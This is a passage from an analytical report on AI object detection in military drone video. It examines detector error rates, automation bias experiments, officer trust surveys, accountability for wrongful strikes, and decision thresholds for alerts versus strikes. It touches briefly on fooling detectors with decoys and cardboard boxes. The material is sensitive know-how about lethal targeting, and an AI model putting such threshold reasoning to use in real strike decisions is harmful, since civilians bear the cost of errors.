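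McKenzie told reporters that eight hours of watching meant that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces lacked the time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours covers only one working day. Without several other days to compare it with, the strike cell could not know that moving jugs and passengers around Kabul was the driver's normal routine.

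One member of Maven's team later wrote that AI on drone cameras would have saved the victims. It could plausibly have done so in the last two minutes, but much less plausibly in the eight hours before. Current language models can propose an innocent explanation when asked, but they would have received the same intelligence about a white Corolla and might have made the same connection.

Neither case shows how often analysts are wrong. These strikes drew investigations because they killed civilians, and there is no comparable record of times when analysts correctly called off an attack or failed to notice a real attack.

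### How human and machine errors differ

Suppose an analyst and a detector each find 84 per cent of vehicles. The analyst may miss a truck because of tiredness or a glance at another screen, and a colleague might well catch it. The detector may find every familiar vehicle but miss a new kind of launcher that makes up the other 16 per cent. Every copy of the model will then miss that launcher under the same conditions, so an enemy who discovers the gap can exploit it on every feed until engineers fix it. However, engineers can fix all the copies at once, and the software does not get tired during a long shift.

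People's errors are not always independent either. In Uruzgan, the crew and the screeners were in different US states, but both reported weapons that did not exist. They were looking at the same images, and the crew had instructions to look for weapons. In Kabul, extra drones gave the strike cell more views of the car, but everyone interpreting them had received the same warning.

A person is easier to question than a detector, which gives no reasons for its labels. After the Kabul strike, Said suggested assigning someone in the strike cell to argue that suspicious activity could be harmless, according to Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021). But a challenge can make an assessment worse when the challenger wants a particular answer. The Predator crew wanted to see an enemy, and their challenge to their colleagues weakened a correct report of children.

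### Combining a person with a detector

A person and a detector can find more together than either does alone, depending on how far their misses overlap. If the person finds a share *h* of the objects, and the machine finds a share *q* of the ones the person misses, then

combined recall = *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*

The 18th Airborne Corps figures are 84 per cent for the person and 60 per cent for the machine. If their misses are independent, *q* is 0.60 and together they find nearly 94 per cent of the objects, as calculated earlier. If the machine finds only objects that the person has already found, *q* is zero and the combined figure stays at 84 per cent. If the machine finds everything the person misses, *q* is 1 and together they find all the objects.

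The real figure is probably between the first two. Suppose 10 of 100 vehicles are under nets, where neither the analyst nor the detector can find them, and their misses are independent for the other 90. The analyst misses 6 of those and the detector misses 30, so both miss about 2. Together they find 88, which is 4 more than the analyst alone. The gain would be nearly 10 if all their misses were independent. To find out how much a detector would add, testers therefore need to measure its recall on the objects analysts miss, which can be far lower than its overall recall.

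In the Air Force experiment with simulated video, one group saw marks from an imitation detector that found 60 per cent of the targets, and another saw marks from one that found 90 per cent. A third group, which saw no marks, found 95.2 per cent of the targets. If people's misses had been independent of the detector's and they had accepted every correct mark, the first two groups would have found about 98 and 99.5 per cent, but they found 94.6 and 94.4 per cent. Carretta and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to leave much room for improvement, and that people still had to scan every screen to see the marks. With only six people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

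Extra detections also bring false alarms. Suppose there are 100 real vehicles, and the person raises 6 false alarms and the machine 60, so that half of the machine's reports are wrong. Suppose also that their misses are independent and they never raise the same false alarm.

| Who decides | Real vehicles found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 84 | 6 | 93% |
| Machine alone | 60 | 60 | 50% |
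| Accept a report from either | 94 | 66 | 59% |
| Person checks the machine's additional reports | 92 | 12 | 88% |
| Accept only what both report | 50 | 0 | 100% |

The fourth row assumes that the person checking the machine's reports accepts 80 per cent of the real vehicles and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms. Checking keeps most of the machine's benefit, but the work is discouraging. Of the roughly 70 machine reports that are new to the person, fewer than 10 are correct, a precision of 14 per cent. The machine's other correct reports concern vehicles the person has already found, so an analyst may come to see the software as nearly always wrong, even though half of its reports are right.

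Requiring the person and the detector to agree misses half the vehicles, so it suits a decision to attack better than a search. The figure of zero false alarms in that row is optimistic, because a person and a detector can both mistake a stick for a rifle.

A second analyst who also found 84 per cent would do better than the machine, bringing the combined total to 97 per cent if the two analysts' misses were independent. But putting a second analyst on each of the 80 feeds would require about 350 more people.

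## Trust and reliance: when people follow a machine's reading

How much an analyst gains from a detector depends on what the analyst does when the two disagree. An analyst who always defers to the software repeats all its mistakes, and one who always overrules it gains nothing from its correct detections. Psychologists studied this choice long before Project Maven, mostly with pilots, factory operators and students. They distinguish between what people think of a machine and how they use its output.

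### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour; an analyst relies on a detector by acting on its output. Trustworthiness is how well the system itself performs the task in the conditions at hand.

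In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes what people intend to do. Whether they act on that intention also depends on their workload, the time they have and their confidence in their own ability. An officer who distrusts a detector may still rely on it if they have 80 feeds, four analysts and an order to use the software.

Conversely, an analyst may trust a detector that worked well last month and fail to notice that it has stopped processing one of the feeds. The screen shows no boxes, as it would if the road were empty. Something similar happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

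A person's trust can also match a system's average performance but be wrong for every specific condition. The detector discussed earlier finds 95 per cent of vehicles on bare ground and 20 per cent in snow. An analyst who thinks of it as "about 80 per cent reliable" trusts it too little on bare ground and far too much in snow. Lee and See say that such trust has poor resolution, because it changes little or not at all when the system's capability changes a lot.

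### Automation bias and the rejection of useful aids

Lee and See take the terms "misuse" and "disuse" from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when it is not reliable enough to justify that, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. A common cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

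Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting the software's labelling of a rock as a truck, and an error of omission by overlooking a real truck because the software drew no box around it.

People have died from both misuse and disuse of automated systems. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the automated system and partly to the habit of leaving it on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

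Rejecting a system counts as disuse only if the system would have helped. The special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's early software may have been right, since they found it useless until a contractor worked with them. Pooled results from earlier experiments suggested that aids more than about 70 per cent reliable improve people's performance, while less reliable ones harm it. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, warns that this figure averages very different tasks and needs more study before anyone applies it to finding vehicles on a battlefield. Maven's reported 60 per cent is below the threshold, so it matters whether the threshold holds for this task.

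False alarms can lead people to stop using a system. In some experiments they made people less willing to respond to alerts and less willing to assume that all was well when the system gave no alert. Missed targets mainly had the second effect. If a low display threshold causes so many false alarms that analysts stop looking at the boxes, they may find fewer trucks even though the system marks more of them.

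Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If *a* is the share of the software's reports that are correct and *k* is the share of wrong reports that the reviewer catches, then

share of reports that are wrong and uncaught = (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*)

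Suppose 90 per cent of reports are correct and a wary reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes. The reviewer then misses two wrong reports in every 100. If engineers raise the share of correct reports to 95 per cent, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 40 per cent of the mistakes, the reviewer misses three. If 99 per cent of reports are correct, even the relaxed reviewer misses only 0.6 in every 100. A modest improvement in a detector can therefore lead to more uncaught mistakes if reviewers relax, while a large one probably leads to fewer.

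### Experiments with students, the public and cadets

The experiment closest to searching drone video is also one of the oldest. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post. The students initially assumed that the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

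Explaining to the students why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust in it and made them rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation made errors seem less alarming but did not help the students tell a good aid from a bad one.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described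 its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with some background, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough about AI to be impressed by it but don't yet recognise its limits. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

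This is evidence about reliance, but not directly about automation bias, because changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as create one. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had little reason to prefer their first answers to the advice.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

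| Measure | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

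The two groups reported almost the same trust in AI, but the cadets followed its mistakes less than half as often. People's attitudes to AI also did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Asking analysts how much they trust a detector is therefore a poor way for an army to find out whether they depend on it too much.

The last row probably exaggerates how often people dismissed good advice, because the researchers counted every failure to switch after correct advice as a rejection. The cadets' figures come from 516 rounds. That is almost exactly the number expected (236 × 5 × 0.44, or about 519) if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed was counted as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of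 the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The researchers suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgment, but say they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and these cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, sex, age, attitudes and knowledge of AI, but it cannot isolate the effect of military education. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is also based on only 20 errors by cadets.

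### What volunteers can reveal about working analysts

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel on this task, because there was no reason to expect the two to differ. The West Point results weaken that argument and also make it doubtful that cadets can stand in for analysts who have watched drone video for ten years.

Every participant in these aircraft experiments also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using a detector usually sees a truck with the software's box already around it. Forming an opinion first probably makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, so the experiments may underestimate automation bias at a ground station. They could not measure errors of omission either, because nobody had the chance to overlook an object that the AI had failed to mark.

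In other ways the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Participants saw each aircraft for a few seconds and could not rewind, zoom in or ask a colleague, and no lives depended on their answers. No public experiment appears to have measured how working drone-video analysts respond to a detector's correct and incorrect boxes. The available studies show that people make both kinds of mistake, at rates that differ between groups, but they cannot be used to estimate the rate for any military unit.

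### Officers who support systems they do not trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, where many of America's future generals and admirals study. The officers read about an imaginary military AI system that worked on either battlefield tactics or overall strategy, under either human or machine oversight. They then rated how much they trusted and supported it (Lushenko 2023, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

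Trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower when machines oversaw it and 10.5 per cent lower when humans did, compared with a group that read a neutral description. Support for battlefield AI overseen by machines was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the neutral group, and officers supported this use more than they trusted it. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox" and suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare they dislike.

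An officer may reasonably doubt an AI system and still want it because it is faster than the alternative or because an enemy has one. A general's public support for AI is therefore poor evidence that the general trusts it.

In a separate survey that month, nearly 100 officers at the same colleges each rated nine randomly generated descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports the results on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). Average trust was 0.68 when the technology collected intelligence, about 0.07 higher than when it carried out strikes. Trust averaged 0.70 at the highest level of precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest.

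Officers were more comfortable with AI that gathers information than with AI that kills, which agrees with what leaders such as Whitworth have said. But the differences are modest. Raising precision from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by less than half a point on the original five-point scale, and even the lowest score was above the neutral midpoint. These averages suggest lukewarm trust rather than the scepticism Lushenko describes.

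In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that nearly 500 university students training as officers trusted such systems more than the senior officers did. The students were also more willing to accept misidentified targets, particularly if the technology contributed a great deal to the mission. This seems to conflict with the caution seen at West Point, but cadets may just respond differently to questions about an imaginary war than to a picture of an aircraft.

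None of these surveys asked specifically about drone video, and the officers were volunteers who do not represent the US military as a whole. There is less evidence from other countries, but an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* suggests that Ukrainian forces do not yet trust the technology either.

### Confidence scores, explanations and training

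Telling people how reliable an aid is can help them judge when to rely on it. In a simulated combat task with 24 participants, those who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their reliance more appropriately as that reliability changed. Participants' trust in the aid predicted whether they relied on it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not by themselves. This fits Lee and See's view that what people know about a machine affects how they use it through their trust in it.

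However, a confidence score shown to analysts has to be accurate. The Air Force's experimental program had a confidence score of 90 per cent when it was right about 25 per cent of the time, so displaying the score would have encouraged analysts to follow the program when they should not have.

General assurances about an adviser can also increase people's reliance on it without showing whether its advice is right. The West Point cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-placed confidence. But the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict its accuracy, although it was sensible for the cadets to take it into account. Officers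 could make the same mistake with an accredited model if the accreditation does not cover the conditions in which they use it.

Explanations do not always help people judge when to trust a machine. The students at Cameron University relied more on the aid after an explanation, whether or not that reliance was warranted. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people think critically and check the answer for themselves worked better.

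Software at a ground station might hide its label until the analyst has identified the object. This would preserve the analyst's independent judgment but slow the work that the software was meant to speed up. It makes more sense for a possible weapon than for a routine sighting of a car.

Supervisors could also measure the problem directly by inserting known false detections into old footage and recording how many the analysts reject. This would give a measured value for *k* to replace the invented one. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans.

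Training is promising but unproved. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none, so a short course that mainly promotes what AI can do might increase automation bias. Practice on footage where the detector is known to fail would address that risk by showing analysts which of its answers to doubt.

### Who answers for a mistake

A detector that errs too often or unpredictably needs better engineering. But some officers have another reason to withhold trust. Admiral Bradley said that machines cannot be held accountable, and no improvement in accuracy would change that.

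Lee and See quote the sociologist Bernard Barber, who distinguished between expecting someone to be competent and expecting them to meet moral obligations to others. A detector can be competent at finding trucks, but it has no obligations to the people in them, and nobody can reprimand it, put it on trial or ask it to apologise to their families.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons. He argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. The programmer may have warned that the system would make mistakes, and could not foresee every choice it would make. The commander could not fully control those choices. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. If it is unfair to blame any of them, nobody is responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

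Drone video analysis is a harder case for the argument, because the software only labels a truck and a person still decides what to do. But that person may be unable to tell why the software chose its label. C2COE (2025), a NATO centre for command and control, notes that models can become so complex that even their creators struggle to explain the models' decisions. If the label is wrong, an officer who ordered a strike because of it could plausibly say afterwards that the mistake was not foreseeable.

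One reply is that people still made the important choices. A commentary in Defense One (2024) points out that when Israel used Gospel and Lavender, two systems for recommending targets, humans decided to tolerate a reported error rate of 10 per cent. People who accept a known error rate can be held responsible for the errors that follow. For drone video, they would include the officer who sets the display threshold and the officer who decides whether a strike cell may act on unchecked alerts.

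Holding people responsible for decisions made with AI works best when they had real control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes agency in war as increasingly distributed between humans and machines. Writing about Ukraine, The Cipher Brief raises the concern that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly evaluate. If that happens, investigators can blame the person who signed off, but that person may not have been able to prevent the mistake.

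*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes that opaque AI systems should have human handlers, as working animals do. An army dog that searches for explosives cannot be held accountable for missing a bomb, but its handler knows what it can do and is responsible for how it is used. The paper concedes that comparing AI to familiar animals such as dogs could lead people to trust it more than they should. Software updates are another problem with the comparison, because a handler's experience with one version may not help much in predicting how the next will behave. Maven's team revised one algorithm six times in about eight days.

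Human accountability can be weak in practice. Nobody was punished for the 2021 Kabul strike, although people made every decision. But investigators could ask those people what they had seen and believed, and used the answers to recommend changes. A detector's records can show its label and score, but they contain no reasons for anyone to challenge.

The hardest objection to answer is that requiring people to identify targets could lead to more deaths. Suppose that people wrongly identify five targets in 100 and software wrongly identifies two. Insisting on human identification would then cause three extra mistakes for every 100 targets, and it would be hard to tell the victims' families that accountability was worth it. Defenders of accountability can answer that the prospect of blame makes people careful, so removing it might raise the error rate later, but evidence could refute this. Others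 think each victim is owed a person who can be held responsible, whatever the error rates. Their disagreement with those who would minimise deaths is moral, and test results cannot settle it.

Blame can also distort an officer's judgment. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people condemn harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. A commander may lose their career for following a false detection and killing a family, but may never face an inquiry for ignoring a correct detection and letting someone planting a bomb escape. Commanders therefore have a personal reason to reject the software even when using it would save more lives.

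Some officers treat accuracy as a partial substitute for accountability. One of Lushenko's respondents wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". The phrase conflates precision and accuracy, which are different measures, but the respondent evidently meant that a system must make very few mistakes if nobody will answer for them.

Evidence about accuracy also matters to those who refuse any such exchange. *Trust by Design?* (2025), another CIGI paper, argues that military trust in AI should mean "assured reliance", based on clear claims, evidence and accountability. An officer cannot reasonably answer for relying on a detector without knowing how often it fails in the conditions where it is being used. Test results for those conditions would make it fairer to hold the officer responsible, although the machine itself would still not be accountable.

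## How accuracy limits shape the decision to deploy

Commanders usually decide task by task whether to use AI analysis of drone video. The same detector can search last month's footage, alert an analyst, count trucks or propose a target, and an error rate that hardly matters in an archive search may be too high for a strike. The Maven Smart System has even more uses. Every US combatant command has it for intelligence and operations, and Croxton reports that the Pentagon also uses it for logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets. A headquarters' use of Maven is therefore weak evidence of how its officers use the system's detections in drone video.

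### Uses in order of the cost of error

The table orders the main uses by how much harm a false detection can do.

| Use | Cost of a false detection | Who can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching archived video | A few seconds of an analyst's time | The analyst who opens the clip |
| Directing an analyst's attention to live video | A few seconds, and whatever the analyst would otherwise have watched | The analyst who looks at the alert |
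| Counting vehicles | A wrong total, and perhaps a wrong idea of what the enemy is doing | Somebody who checks a sample of the footage |
| Issuing a report without review | A false statement that other units may repeat or act on | A reader who goes back to the video |
| Nominating a target | A wrongful strike, if nobody stops it | The people who approve the attack |

After a roadside bomb explodes, an analyst might search the past week's video for every white van on that road. If the search finds nothing useful, the analyst can lower the display threshold and try again. A miss is harder to correct with live alerts, because the event may be over before anyone rewinds the video. NGA describes its AI as providing "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts", so an alert may turn a camera before a person has looked at it. A false alert still does little harm if the camera can turn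 back. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, the head of US Army Special Operations Command, who told senators in May that AI is a "tool for queuing human action" and no replacement for human decisions.

Refusing even these uses means missing much of what the drones record, because people watch so little of the footage. In an interview republished by techyes, Katrina Manson says the military sometimes managed to analyse as little as 4 per cent of its drone video when Maven began. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread randomly through all the footage, and analysts find 84 per cent of those in the 4 per cent they watch, or about 34 vehicles. A poor detector with a recall and a precision of 50 per cent, running on the other 96 per cent, would raise 960 alerts, 480 of them correct. One analyst spending half a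 minute on each alert could check them all in an eight-hour shift.

Counting depends more on consistency than on accuracy. If testers know a detector's precision and recall on a particular road, they can correct its total:

estimated number = number reported × precision / recall

If a detector with 47 per cent precision and 80 per cent recall reports 170 vehicles, that suggests about 100 are actually there. If those rates stay constant, the detector can show that traffic has doubled even when nobody knows what the rates are. But a detector that finds 95 per cent of vehicles on bare ground and 20 per cent in snow will report a drop of nearly 80 per cent after a snowfall, even if the number of vehicles hasn't changed, and a headquarters might conclude that a brigade had withdrawn.

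When a report goes out without review, its mistakes reach people who never saw the video. If two units repeat the same false detection, a third may mistake them for independent sources. The AI-assisted report that misdescribed a Chinese ship's cargo had already set off military planning, though that case did not involve drone video.

A nomination puts an object forward for attack, but people still have to approve the strike, so the danger depends on how carefully they check. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London think tank RUSI, notes that several Western militaries require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which is looser than strict human control of every action. It adds that commanders and analysts must remain accountable even when nobody explicitly decided to strike.

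### When a detection is worth acting on

A rule from decision theory shows how accurate a detection has to be for each use. Let *p* be the probability that the detection is right. C_false is the extra harm from acting on a false detection instead of ignoring it, and C_miss is the extra harm from ignoring a true detection instead of acting on it. Both must be measured in the same units.

Acting does harm only if the detection is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Ignoring the detection does harm only if it is true, so its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which works out to

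*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a false alert counts as a loss of 1, in wasted analyst effort, and missing a real missile launcher counts as a loss of 100. The threshold for opening an alert is then 1/101, or about a 1 per cent chance that the alert is right. Now suppose a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 50 and a missed chance to strike counts as a loss of 1. The threshold for striking is then 50/51, or about a 98 per cent chance that the target is real.

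In the earlier example of 20 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, about 8 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct at the loose setting and 55 per cent at the strict one. Either rate is high enough for alerts but far too low for strikes.

The rule also shows when poor calibration matters. The Air Force's experimental program reported 90 per cent confidence when it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Both figures are far above the 1 per cent that justifies an analyst's look and below the 98 per cent that a strike requires, so the error would not change either decision. It would change a decision with a threshold between 25 and 90 per cent, for example when an officer needs a detection to be more likely right than wrong before diverting a patrol.

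Officers usually have a third option, which is to check. Suppose a check costs C_check and always gives the right answer. It is then the cheapest choice whenever

C_check / C_miss < *p* < 1 − C_check / C_false

With the loss values given above for strikes and a loss of 0.1 for checking, this range runs from 10 to 99.8 per cent. An officer can reasonably insist on checking a detector that is right 99 per cent of the time, because acting at once has an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, five times the loss from checking. If the target might escape during the check, the loss from checking rises and the range narrows. At a loss of 0.6, it runs from 60 to 98.8 per cent.

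### What the rule leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is the law. If the harm of missing a target were set at 450 instead of 1, the formula would permit a strike on someone with only a 10 per cent chance of being a combatant. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians, whatever the benefit. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The law does not define "doubt" as a percentage, so an officer cannot satisfy the law by calculating *p*. The formula is more useful for showing when a lawful strike would be unwise.

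The rule also treats *p* as a known number. Suppose an officer takes a detector into a new valley and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance it will be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a 5 per cent chance it will be right only 65 per cent of the time. Its expected accuracy is 98.2 per cent, just above the threshold for a strike. A second detector is right 98.2 per cent of the time everywhere. Over 100 strikes, the second detector would cause about two mistakes. The first would probably cause none, but it has a 5 per cent chance of causing about 35.

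The formula gives the same answer for both detectors, but a commander has good reason to treat them differently. Thirty-five wrongful strikes could turn a province against the force. A little testing would probably expose a detector that was right only 65 per cent of the time, because it would get ten independent detections in a row right only about once in 75 attempts.

Another gap is that the rule covers only the boxes a detector draws, but mistakes can also come from relying on an empty screen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that bystanders are in a courtyard. If the detector finds bystanders 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, an empty screen reduces that chance to about 2 per cent. For partly hidden people, whom it might find only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. Treating the absence of boxes as proof that the courtyard is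 empty is one of the most dangerous ways a strike cell can use the detector, and the rule does not cover it because the software has nominated nothing.

Finally, somebody has to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed chance. If it is 10 times as bad, the threshold for striking is 91 per cent, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. A pilot, a lawyer and a villager living under the drone would probably choose different ratios, and testing the detector cannot settle which is right. The harm from an error also changes with use, since the two-hundredth false alarm of a shift does more harm than the first if it makes the analyst stop looking.

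### The argument for reluctance

The argument against relying on a detector for lethal decisions has three premises. Commanders need to know its error rate before using it in decisions that can kill people, nobody knows that rate in new conditions, and human review cannot always make up for not knowing it. If all three are true, a commander in a new place should not allow a strike based on the detector's output alone, or after only a hurried check, until somebody has measured how it performs there.

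**The military needs to know the software's error rate before using it for decisions that can kill.** Without an estimate of *p*, an officer cannot tell whether a detection passes a threshold of 98 per cent or falls far short of it. The best objection is that commanders constantly act on sources with no measured error rate, such as informants, intercepted calls and their own video analysts, so it seems unfair to demand one only from the software. Waiting for an error rate can also kill people. Steckler writes that when a nation's survival is at stake, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early, and that years of delay in supplying mine-resistant vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan led to the deaths of hundreds of US troops.

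Deploying a system too early can also cause harm. Steckler's examples include the M-16 rifle, which the military rushed to Vietnam and which often failed when marines used it, and the B-29 bomber of the Second World War, which went into production before testing was complete. The military lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire. The comparison with armoured vehicles is imperfect, because a vehicle that fails mostly endangers its crew, while a false detection endangers people who had no say in the matter.

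Still, given the objection, it is unreasonable to demand that software be nearly perfect. A commander needs to know whether analysts make fewer grave mistakes with the detector than without it. That is a fairer standard, but someone still has to measure how often analysts make such mistakes in each case.

**Nobody knows the error rate in new conditions.** Maven's early figure of 60 per cent on unfamiliar ground and its later failures in snow support this premise. Hardware can also change the rate. According to Steckler, the best object detectors that fit on small devices in the field perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. The enemy can change it too, through deception. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys and heat-masking cloaks, and US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. Even a recently measured rate may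 no longer hold once the enemy learns what triggers the detector.

If commanders refused to rely on anything whose accuracy was not already known for the mission at hand, they would have to reject every tool and every newly posted analyst, because every mission is new in some way. Units can also measure accuracy on the spot. To be 95 per cent confident that at least 98 per cent of detections are right, testers need 149 correct detections in a row, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.05. If they allow one mistake, they need 236 detections in total. A unit could collect that many separate cars in a day on a busy road, but it would need years for a missile launcher that appears twice a month. Unknown accuracy is therefore a strong objection for rare targets, which tend to be the ones commanders most want to hit, but it becomes a weak one within days for ordinary traffic.

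Human review cannot always make up for a detector's limited accuracy. A reviewer sees the boxes a detector draws but not the objects it misses. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, warns that AI errors could cause civilians to be misidentified as targets even with humans in the loop.

Even careful review can fall short. Suppose 55 per cent of launcher detections are right, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the real launchers and rejects 90 per cent of the false alarms. About 91 per cent of the approved detections are then right, still short of 98 per cent. Adding a second reviewer of the same quality would raise this to almost 99 per cent, but the two together would approve only 64 per cent of the real launchers. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, and in Uruzgan the drone crew and the screeners made the same mistake about rifles.

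Human review of the software's output is a convincing safeguard when reviewers have time. Video is unusually easy to check, because they can rewind it, zoom in or ask for another angle, and without AI they would have to make the same decisions with less help. But if 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to review 5,000 targets a day, the number officials have said the United States can now hit, they could spend less than three minutes on each. A reviewer can check whether a vehicle is a truck in a few seconds, but in Kabul, people who watched a driver for eight hours did not realize he was an aid worker.

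These accuracy limits are therefore a reason to withhold the detector from strikes against rare targets in unfamiliar places, especially when reviewers are short of time, but not to refuse alerts or archive searches. Those lower-risk uses can also supply the missing measurements. Each time an analyst accepts or rejects an alert, the unit learns something about the detector's precision. To learn its recall, somebody also has to watch a random sample of the footage in which it found nothing. A unit that does both can benefit from the detector while measuring it, so it loses much less by waiting to use it for strikes.

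### Testing as a bottleneck

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists test and evaluation as one of eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI. The study concerns autonomous drones, which are harder to test than software that labels video, but much of its reasoning applies to both. US law requires field tests of weapons and equipment under realistic combat conditions, with typical military users. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 per cent of development costs for a fixed-wing aircraft and 15 per cent for a guided weapon.

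Approval can take years. The Navy awarded a contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for surveillance and targeting, in 2012. The aircraft flew the next year, but the Navy could not use it on operations until 2019, and by 2024 had decided to give it up. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier there told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

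That approach works for cheap drones whose failures are obvious. A pilot knows at once when a drone loses its signal and crashes, but users of a failing detector may not notice for months, because a missed truck leaves what looks like an ordinary picture of a road. One advantage of video analysis software is that testers can run a new version on stored footage overnight without flying anything. Steckler agrees that tests of purely digital tools are cheaper and easier to arrange, but says designing tests that resemble war will remain hard.

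Five kinds of terrain, four seasons and two sensors make 40 combinations. Testing one kind of vehicle to the standard of 149 correct detections in each combination would take nearly 6,000 separate vehicles, all labelled correctly, and engineers might revise the model before the testers had finished. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations matter most, and the next war may be fought in conditions they did not test.

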